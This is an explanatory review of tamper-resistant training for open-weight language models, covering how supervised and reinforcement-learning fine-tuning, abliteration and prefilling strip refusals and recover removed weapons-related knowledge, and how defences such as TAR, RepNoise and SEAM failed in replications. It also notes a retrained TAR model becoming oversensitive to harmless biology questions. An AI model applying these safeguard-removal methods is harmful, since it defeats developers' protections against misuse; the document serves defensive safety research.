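# Tamper-resistant training for open-weight language models against reinforcement-learning attackers

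## Open-weight models, tampering, and the two ways to fine-tune a model

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute what text comes next. Anyone can download the weights, run the model without asking the developer, and train it further. This lets outside researchers study models close to the frontier, but it also lets people misuse them. Developers therefore build safeguards into the weights before release, for instance by training the model to refuse requests for help with a crime or by keeping texts on dangerous biology out of its training data. Tampering means changing the weights after release to remove a safeguard. Tamper-resistant training is training that a developer does before release to make a safeguard survive tampering.

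Attackers usually tamper with a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on material they choose. A supervised attacker trains the model to imitate example answers. A reinforcement-learning attacker lets the model produce its own answers and reinforces those that score well. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *TokenBuncher* that most studies of harmful fine-tuning assume a supervised attacker, and that most defences work by simulating one. Whether those defences also work against reinforcement learning depends on how the two kinds of training differ and on what the attacker wants.

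### Why the developer can act only before release

A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can filter requests and answers, close the accounts of abusers, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why none of this works reliably once the weights are public. A filter shipped with the model is a separate program that the user can leave out. Nobody can monitor a model on a stranger's machine, and copies stay in circulation after the company withdraws the model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered its users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million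 times a month.

For a similar reason, most training-based defences are unavailable for open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against harmful fine-tuning by when the developer intervenes: before release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards to repair the damage. The last two require the developer to control the fine-tuning, as a company does when customers train its private model through its own service. Someone who has downloaded the weights trains on their own hardware, so the developer can rely only on defences applied before release.

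A small amount of fine-tuning can undo standard safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, largely removed the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning them on at most 100 harmful examples. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20. Both models then complied with harmful requests unlike any in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened the refusals, but less.

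Those models are old, but newer ones have not fared much better. Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks against 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. Five of the models had published defences. The researchers measured harmful compliance with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. None of the nine attacks used reinforcement learning, so the study does not cover the second kind of attacker.

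Safety training may be easy to undo because it changes little in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. If so, an attacker only has to remove the wrapper.

Researchers in this area do not expect any safeguard to last for ever. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that a defence can at best make this onerous. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training a model against simulated supervised attacks, builds this limit into its definition of tamper resistance. The attacker has full access to the weights and a bounded amount of compute, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. The bound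 is well below the compute needed to train the model from scratch, because an attacker with that much compute could simply train a model without safeguards. A safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if it still works after a broad range of strong attacks within the bound.

Researchers disagree about how many fine-tuning steps current defences can withstand. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more. Casper and colleagues put the state of the art at several hundred, counting only tests by people who did not develop the defence. The number of steps is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, since they estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

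### Compliance, knowledge and skill

Three different aims go under the name of harmful fine-tuning, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

An attacker may want a model to comply with harmful requests that it is able to help with but declines. A refusal safeguard is meant to keep it declining. Because the underlying ability is intact, Qi and colleagues could remove refusals cheaply, and reinforcement learning can remove them too. OpenAI demonstrated this on its own model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b further, with rewards for answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At the time of their survey, Casper and colleagues knew of no other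 frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

An attacker may instead want knowledge that the developer removed. A knowledge-removal safeguard aims to leave the model unable to help even if it complies with a request. The developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns the material, or make the finished model "unlearn" it through further training. Researchers mostly evaluate both methods with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions test expert knowledge closely related to weapons without asking for anything hazardous in itself.

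Unlearning has a poor record of removing information from model weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts a fact as removed only if the weights would be the same had the fact been different. For example, the weights could not depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If they still do, an attacker may be able to recover the true answer. Deeb and Roger split a body of unlearned facts into two independent sets, retrained the model on one, and tested it on the other. The retrained models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would recover some of that accuracy, but far less than 88%, so the facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures more generally that current unlearning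 methods suppress sensitive outputs while the knowledge remains in the model's internal representations.

Filtering the training data has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without the biology in question, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text (a token is a word or a piece of one). But the models could still use the missing knowledge when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such retrieval. The quality of the filter also matters. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were about what one would expect from its general ability.

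The remaining aim is to give the model a skill it never had. The important case is acting as an autonomous agent, which involves planning over many steps, using a browser or a command line, and reacting to the results. A developer might publish a model that answers questions well but is poor at such work, and hope that it stays poor. This safeguard would be a limit on agency. It differs from the other two because the weights contain nothing hidden for the attacker to uncover, so the attacker has to teach the model the skill.

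Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this as well. They trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with a web browser and on capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles whose solution is a hidden string) in a command-line environment. They assumed an attacker with a compute budget in the millions of dollars and used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. Overall, the trained model still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. The experiment is weak evidence either way about whether a limit on agency would survive such training. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, including training with a browser, so the attackers were improving a skill the model already had.

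Whatever the aim, the attacker also needs the model to stay capable. Feng and colleagues treat this as a separate objective, since an uncensored model that can no longer reason is of little use for complex tasks. Hossain and colleagues enforce it by limiting the loss in capability to 10%, because they found that some heavily tampered models score as harmful but aren't capable of doing much harm.

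### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $a_i$ that the attacker wants the model to give. Qi and colleagues write the attack as a search for the change in the weights that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $m$ for the number of examples, and $p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the model gives exactly this answer to this prompt. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the answer is a product over its tokens and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

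$$\log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x_i, a_{i,<t}).$$

Each term is the cross-entropy loss for one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It measures how far the model's predicted distribution is from a target distribution, which here puts all its probability on the token in the example.

Suppose a safety-trained model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the first word of a compliant answer. That word adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the loss, but only about 0.1 once training has raised its probability to 0.9. The training signal is therefore present from the first step and strongest where the model is least likely to write what the attacker wants. This holds even if the model would never have produced the answer by itself. Because somebody else wrote the answer, it can also contain information that the model lacks.

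### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning the attacker writes no answers. The model produces them, and the training raises the average score that they earn. In the notation of *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on cheaper fine-tuning, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), $y$ is an answer that the model samples, and $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score, or reward. One sampled answer or sequence of actions is called a rollout. Because the answers come from the model being trained ($y \sim \pi_\theta$), the training data change whenever the weights do, whereas in supervised training the answers stay fixed.

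Several algorithms optimize this objective. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most recent attacks and defences use. Older methods train a second network, about the same size as the model, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO saves a lot of memory by comparing the model's answers with one another instead.

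One GRPO step runs as follows. The model first samples a group of $K$ rollouts for the same prompt. Take $K = 4$. A scorer then gives each rollout a reward; say three fail and one succeeds, so that the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Next comes the comparison. Each rollout receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k - \bar{R})^2}.$$

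The mean is 0.25. The squared differences are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once. They add up to 0.75, a quarter of that is 0.1875, and the square root is about 0.433. Each failed rollout therefore gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$, and the successful one gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$. (This follows the formula in Feng and colleagues, which divides by $K$. Dividing by $K-1$, as some software does, would give $-0.5$ and $+1.5$.)

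The final step updates the weights. Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, and the update makes the tokens of the successful rollout more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to the advantages. A clip and a penalty keep the update small. The clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its value when it was sampled, and the penalty discourages drifting from a reference copy of the model. The model then samples again with its new weights.

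The comparison step has two effects that later matter for defence. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a small difference between rollouts trains the model as strongly as a large one. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, for example, produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. A rare success also counts for more in a larger group. If one rollout in $K$ succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 1.73 for a group of four and 7.9 for the groups of 64 that DeepSeek used to train its model.

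If all four rewards are equal, whether the answers all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards cause no update. Only the penalty still changes the weights, pulling them back towards the reference copy. *RePO* (2025), a proposal for reusing old rollouts, notes that this happens when tasks are much too easy or much too hard, and when the model's answers become too similar. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) likewise reports that learning stalls when the candidates are alike. Variety among the candidates, called exploration, prevents this.

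A model that refuses a request in every rollout earns the same low reward each time, which gives the attacker nothing to reinforce. A safeguard could exploit this, but only if the model refuses almost without exception. If the model refuses a prompt with probability 0.99, at least one compliant answer appears about 4% of the time in four independent rollouts and about 47% of the time in 64. One such answer is enough to start reinforcing compliance, and the next round of samples will contain more. If the scorer gives higher rewards to slightly more forthcoming refusals, the attacker does not need even one compliant answer.

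A skill that the model lacks is harder to teach with reinforcement learning, which can select only among things that the model does. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the most common of a 7-billion-parameter model's $K$ sampled answers right more often, but did not change how often at least one of the $K$ was right. The model had become more reliable at problems that it could already sometimes solve, without solving new ones. The paper suggests that its plain sampling method and narrow set of questions may be partly to blame, so this single result from 2024 does not establish a ceiling. An agent that works with tools can also learn from text that it did not write, such as web pages and error messages. Still, it matters to a reinforcement-learning attacker whether the model never had a skill or rarely shows it, while a supervised attacker with good demonstrations need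 not care.

### What each attacker must supply

*DeepSeekMath* gives a common form for both kinds of training, which makes the trade plain. In each, the weights move along

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

the direction that makes the tokens of an answer $y$ more probable, multiplied by a coefficient $c_t$. For supervised fine-tuning the answers come from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. For GRPO the answers come from the model, and the coefficient is, before clipping, the advantage, which can be negative. The supervised attacker therefore has to bring good answers and needs no means of judging them. The reinforcement-learning attacker has to bring a judge.

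Feng and colleagues count it as a major practical advantage that the reinforcement-learning attack needs no example answers. Their attack used the same harmful prompts as the supervised attack, plus a moderation model to score the results, and it did more damage with equal compute. The advantage is small for removing a few refusals, since ten or a hundred example answers are easy to get. It grows with the difficulty of the task, because worked examples of long, expert work are scarce. The attack takes more computation, because the model must write several full answers to every prompt before it can learn from them. It can still require expertise, too. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets probably took more knowledge to assemble than a novice has.

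The judge can be another model or a program. A learned reward is a score from a model, such as a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. It can grade anything, including free prose, on a fine scale, but it makes mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* mentions that about a fifth of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset for judging mathematical reasoning, are wrong, and that the training algorithms treat whatever score they get as correct. With enough training against an imperfect classifier, a model may end up writing text that scores as harmful but is of no use to anyone.

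A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result, such as whether an answer matches the key or code passes its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open account of how to train a language model after pretraining, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which such a check replaces the reward model. The score is hard to game if the check is good. It is also sparse, often just 0 or 1 at the end of a long attempt, which makes the case of four equal rewards common.

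The attacker's aim largely settles which kind of reward is available.

| What the attacker wants | Safeguard in the way | A supervised attacker supplies | A reinforcement-learning attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with refused requests | Refusal training | Harmful requests with compliant answers | Harmful requests and a learned reward |
| Removed knowledge | Unlearning or data filtering | Texts or answers on the subject | Questions with an answer key, or a learned reward |
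| A skill the model never had | Limit on agency | Demonstrations of the whole task | Tasks with a program that checks success |

The attack in the knowledge row could be useful even to an attacker who already has the answer key. Deeb and Roger's experiment shows that training a model on the facts the attacker has can bring back others the attacker lacks, provided they are still in the weights.

The skill row poses a different problem for the developer. A program that checks whether an agent finished a command-line task contains nothing harmful, and a company that wants a model to maintain its servers would use the same one. Wallace and colleagues point out that training for ordinary science or security work could produce dangerous biology or security abilities as a by-product. A limit on agency that stopped this attacker would also stop every customer who wanted to train their own agent,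 whereas refusal training hinders few legitimate users.

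## Training a model against a simulated supervised attacker

To help a safeguard survive tampering, a developer can simulate the tampering before release. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. After several hundred repetitions, the attack should no longer work. Researchers call the simulated attack the inner loop and the adjustment of the original weights the outer loop.

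The best-documented method of this kind is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues applied to Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used it to protect two safeguards: refusal of harmful requests and removal of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

### How TAR works

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For refusals, Llama's existing safety training was enough. For weapons-related knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues built a safeguard that they call Random Mapping. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Random Mapping trains the model to turn the hidden states of texts on the forbidden subject into noise, by minimising

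$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1-\left|\frac{h_\theta(x)\cdot v(x)}{\|h_\theta(x)\|\,\|v(x)\|}\right|\right]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}),$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state and $v(x)$ is a random vector that stays fixed for each token. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, so the bracket shrinks to zero as the hidden state lines up with the noise. The last term is the usual loss for predicting text, computed on a "retain set" of material that the model should keep.

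The outer loop then looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack on $\theta$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of attackers sampled during training. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and the retain loss is low if the unattacked model is still good at everything else. The factors $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ weight the two losses.

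Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity safeguard against six simulated attackers, each of which ran 64 steps of supervised fine-tuning on all of the model's weights. The attackers differed in learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and in training text. Some used one of two collections of biology texts, and others trained on harmless text before switching to the forbidden subject. The refusal safeguard had three attackers, which trained the model to imitate harmful answers from a public dataset. All of these attackers are supervised, which Tamirisa and colleagues state is their focus. In their list of limitations, they call for future tests against a wider range of tampering.

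Tamirisa and colleagues got much better results when the tamper-resistance loss maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions than when it maximised the attacker's own loss, the cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, after which it came back down and the attack succeeded. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the entropy can be at most $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. At that value, the attacked model gives every token equal probability when it reads text on the forbidden subject. With the entropy loss, the simulated attackers eventually failed throughout their 64 steps.

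For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used the loss from direct preference optimization, a common training method that takes pairs of answers and makes one more probable relative to the other. Entropy would be a poor target here because a refusal is a fluent sentence. In TAR, the loss is low if the model still prefers the refusal to the harmful answer after the attack. In both settings, they computed the loss on examples that the simulated attacker had not trained on.

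The retain loss applies to the weights before any attack. It is the average, over texts $x$ from the retain set, of

$$\ell(\theta;x)+\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|^2.$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the text. The second keeps the hidden states close to $h_0(x)$, the hidden states of the model with only the initial safeguard.

The remaining difficulty is how to improve $\theta$ when the loss depends on weights that an attack has already changed. Write the attacked weights as $\theta'=\theta+\delta(\theta)$, where $\delta(\theta)$, the attack vector, is the total change that the attack made. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

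$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta+\delta(\theta))=\left(I+\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta').$$

The matrix $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ describes how the attack would have gone differently from a slightly different starting point. For an eight-billion-parameter model it has eight billion rows and as many columns, and computing its effect would mean differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR leaves it out. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it, unchanged, to the original ones. Tamirisa and colleagues call this a straight-through approximation, and it's the same shortcut that first-order versions of MAML use. (MAML, or model-agnostic meta-learning, is a method for finding weights from which a model quickly learns new tasks. TAR turns the aim round, and looks for weights from which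 the attacker's task is hard to learn.)

A toy case shows when the shortcut is accurate. The model has a single weight $\theta$, and the attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\theta^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta c$, so after 64 steps the true value of $1+\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ is $(1-\eta c)^{64}$. The shortcut replaces this value with 1. The error is small if $\eta c=0.001$, where the true value is 0.94, but large if $\eta c=0.05$, where it is about 0.04. The shortcut can therefore give the outer loop an inaccurate estimate of the effect of its updates where the loss curves sharply or the simulated attack is long.

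Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps for the knowledge safeguards and 100 for refusals. Each outer step had 64 inner steps, for totals of 48,000 and 6,400 steps of simulated fine-tuning. To save computation, they took several attacks from each run, since a 64-step attack passes through the weights that every shorter attack on the same data would reach. They computed the tamper-resistance loss at some of these points, for instance every fourth, and added up the gradients. These attacks all lie on one path, so they vary less than separately drawn attacks would. Training needed eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and they list the computation needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

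### Results against supervised attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models with 26 supervised fine-tuning runs for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects. These test attacks ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones. They differed in optimizer, learning rate and schedule, batch size and data, and some used a biology dataset that was not used in the defence. The next table gives accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, where blind guessing scores 25%. RMU is an unlearning method that has no simulated attacker.

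| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | RMU after attack (average) | General knowledge without defence | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Fine-tuning restored nearly everything that RMU had suppressed, while the TAR models stayed much closer to chance accuracy. Training against simulated attacks accounts for most of the difference. After the test attacks, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 61.6% with only Random Mapping, the initial safeguard, and 35.2% with the full method. With the simulated attacks but without Random Mapping, accuracy was 35.5% after the test attacks but 47.3% before them, so Random Mapping mainly protects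 a model that nobody has tampered with.

Tamper-resistant training lowered general-knowledge accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. A developer can preserve more general knowledge by accepting less tamper resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues reduced $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 for biosecurity, general-knowledge accuracy recovered to 62.5%, but accuracy on biosecurity questions after the attacks rose to 39.9%.

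How well the defence worked against new attacks depended on which attacks were in the simulation. An earlier version of TAR had no simulated attacker who switched from harmless to forbidden text, and attacks that mixed the two broke it, bringing accuracy back to 58.7%. Adding the switching attacker lowered this to 29.7% and also helped against the other test attacks. Even the finished version held up unevenly against attackers who used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps, and models trained with longer simulations withstood longer attacks.

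The results for refusals were much weaker. Before tampering, the TAR model complied with 31.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 14.7% for ordinary Llama, so TAR had made it less safe in normal use. After tampering, the TAR model complied with 63.9% (61.7% according to the paper's text) and Llama with 72.5%. The model's score in a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The refusal results are more relevant to whether TAR could stop a reinforcement-learning attacker, because refusals are the safeguard that such an attacker can remove most easily.

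The knowledge results also need careful interpretation because a TAR model that resists an attack tends to break. In one 1,000-step biosecurity test, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, and the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about the first 200 steps. A model in that state fails every test, whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights. Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that general knowledge is also low after attacks that TAR withstands, and argue that preserving it is the attacker's responsibility. But a customer whose legitimate training data happen to include forbidden material could also end up with a damaged model. Fine-tuning on clearly unrelated economics texts worked, raising the biosecurity model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% without bringing back much of the forbidden knowledge.

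### RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP and SEAM

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed RepNoise, which tries to remove harmful information so thoroughly that no attacker can recover it. It has no inner loop. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The stability term preserves performance on harmless text, and the ascent term makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The noise term pushes the hidden states of harmful text towards random values at every layer, much as Random Mapping does. Without the noise term, harmful fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate brought the model's harmfulness score to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for an undefended model, while full RepNoise kept it at 0.13. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large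 Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which freezing the lower layers made RepNoise almost entirely ineffective, while freezing the upper layers made almost no difference. Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the weights, minimises the usual supervised loss on harmful questions with given answers, and can run only a limited number of training steps.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a much smaller attack. They observe that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on harmful answers, and they call this movement the harmful perturbation. If $h(\theta)$ is the harmful loss and $\theta'$ the weights after a simulated perturbation, Booster adds a penalty that grows with the drop $h(\theta)-h(\theta')$, so a harmful perturbation should achieve little. TAR aims for a safeguard that still works after the attack, whereas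 Booster aims only to slow the attack's progress. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker is a customer of a company's fine-tuning service who uploads harmful examples. Since they apply Booster during safety training, before any customer fine-tuning, a developer could also use it on a model before publishing the weights.

CTRAP, short for Collapse Trap, aims to make a successful attack worthless. During safety training, the developer prepares the model so that if an attacker keeps applying updates that undo its safety, it also loses its general ability to use language. Harmless fine-tuning should not trigger this collapse. Like Booster, CTRAP is designed for a fine-tuning service whose customers may supply harmful examples.

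SEAM pursues a similar goal by coupling two gradients. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its main loss as the cosine similarity between the gradient $g_h$ of the loss on harmful answers and the gradient $g_b$ of the loss on ordinary ones. Minimising this similarity pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions. A supervised attacker's step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$, which changes the loss on ordinary text by about $-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b$. If the gradients point in opposite directions, $g_h\cdot g_b$ is negative, so the step that makes the model more harmful also makes it less competent on ordinary text. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers directly and trains the model on refusals to keep it stable. It is designed against an attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers, since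 it sets the gradient on those answers against the ordinary one.

### What happened when other researchers repeated the tests

The developers of these defences chose the attacks used in their own papers. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested RepNoise and the biosecurity version of TAR, using the models their developers had published. It used only fine-tuning attacks, the kind both defences had assumed. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 study on cheap removal of refusals.

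Random variation between runs was enough to defeat both RepNoise and TAR. The original RepNoise code presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues only shuffled them and ran each attack five times. The published results were within the range they found. But at the two higher learning rates that Rosati and colleagues had tested, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks that, according to the original paper, had failed or only partly succeeded. In each case, the most successful of five runs brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to what Llama had before the defence. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence should be judged by its worst run.

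Other ordinary variations mattered as much. The attacks succeeded more consistently against both defences when they used a widely used public training program instead of the original researchers' own. Qi and colleagues also found that, when TAR worked, the attacker's gradients became extremely large in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model. Attacks that kept early training numerically stable recovered most of the knowledge every time. TAR seems to have made fine-tuning unstable more than it removed knowledge, which may explain why it resisted some settings and not others.

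Fine-tuning on harmless data also supports that reading. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on its retain set, which should contain nothing the model was meant to forget, it regained most of its biosecurity accuracy. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples likewise restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Harmless data could not have restored the information if training had removed it.

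Averaging the original results across attacks had also made TAR look stronger. Of the 28 test attacks on the biosecurity safeguard, 20 used the same approach on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which both groups found to break TAR, so LoRA barely affected the average. In security, the best attacker matters more than the average one, because people who want to remove a safeguard will copy whatever works.

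Tamirisa and colleagues responded to these findings in an appendix. Part of the retain data for their first published model had contained forbidden material, which explained why Qi and colleagues could get accuracy above 45% just by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format. Retraining fixed this weakness, but Qi and colleagues found that the new model was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Tamirisa and colleagues also discovered that a software bug had made their test attacks reuse example orders from training, so the attacks were less new than they had seemed. After fixing the bug, they confirmed that resistance to a 1,000-step attack varied with the order of examples, but found it stable at 500 steps in nearly all cases. They accordingly reduced their claim from resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps in the preprint's abstract to hundreds in the conference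 version.

This settles only part of the disagreement. The corrected results, which average three runs of each attack, support the claim that TAR slows down many supervised attackers for 500 steps. They don't show what the best of many attempts would achieve, and TAR is still weak against LoRA. The RepNoise paper had already acknowledged that high learning rates could overcome its defence. Qi and colleagues confirmed with both groups that they had reimplemented the defences correctly, so the failures are unlikely to be due to faulty reproduction.

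Kuo and colleagues attacked SEAM and TAR without any fine-tuning. One of their attacks, abliteration, makes a single edit to the weights that suppresses refusals. The other, prefilling, leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the beginning of the model's answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SEAM alone had reduced compliance with harmful requests to between 0% and 2% on three sets of test requests. Abliteration raised compliance to 73%, 96% and 93%, while prefilling raised it by only 4 to 9 percentage points.

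TAR fared better in these tests, but it's hard to say by how much. Abliteration raised compliance from 5% to 26% on one set of requests and from 4% to 62% on another. On the third, HarmBench, one table in the paper shows a rise from 29% to 33%, while another gives 77% for what should be the same attack. The tests also didn't show TAR at its best, since Kuo and colleagues used it to protect refusals and shortened the simulated attacks to between 4 and 16 steps. The high figures also depend on many attempts, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful answer. An attacker who had chosen ten variants beforehand would still have kept about 85% of the full success rate on average.

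For SEAM, these results show that a defence built around the gradient of harmful training does little against an attacker who never computes that gradient. The model still had the forbidden abilities, so the attacker only had to stop it refusing. Kuo and colleagues propose adding abliteration to the simulated attacks, which cut the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10–20%. This modest gain follows the same pattern as TAR's patch against attackers who switch between harmless and forbidden text. A defence improves against the attacks that its developer thinks to include.

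### What the simulation takes for granted

These defences simulate an attacker that trains on a fixed set of answers, minimises a smooth loss, and stops after a short time. The first two assumptions don't hold for reinforcement learning, and the third is doubtful even for supervised attackers.

In TAR, every simulated attacker trains on texts that someone wrote beforehand. RepNoise scrambles the hidden states of harmful question-and-answer pairs from a dataset, and SEAM needs the gradient on given harmful answers. A reinforcement-learning attacker has no such answers, and the training data change as the model does. Consider again the group of four rollouts from the explanation of GRPO, with three refusals and one compliant answer. The update follows

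$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}A_k\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x),$$

with advantages of about $-0.58$ for each refusal and $+1.73$ for the compliant answer. The three negative advantages add up to as much as the positive one, so half of the total weight in this update goes towards making refusals less likely. None of the simulated attackers in TAR does that directly, since they only make given answers more likely. SEAM sets the gradient on harmful answers against the gradient on ordinary ones, but nothing in its loss controls what happens to general ability when an attacker pushes refusals down.

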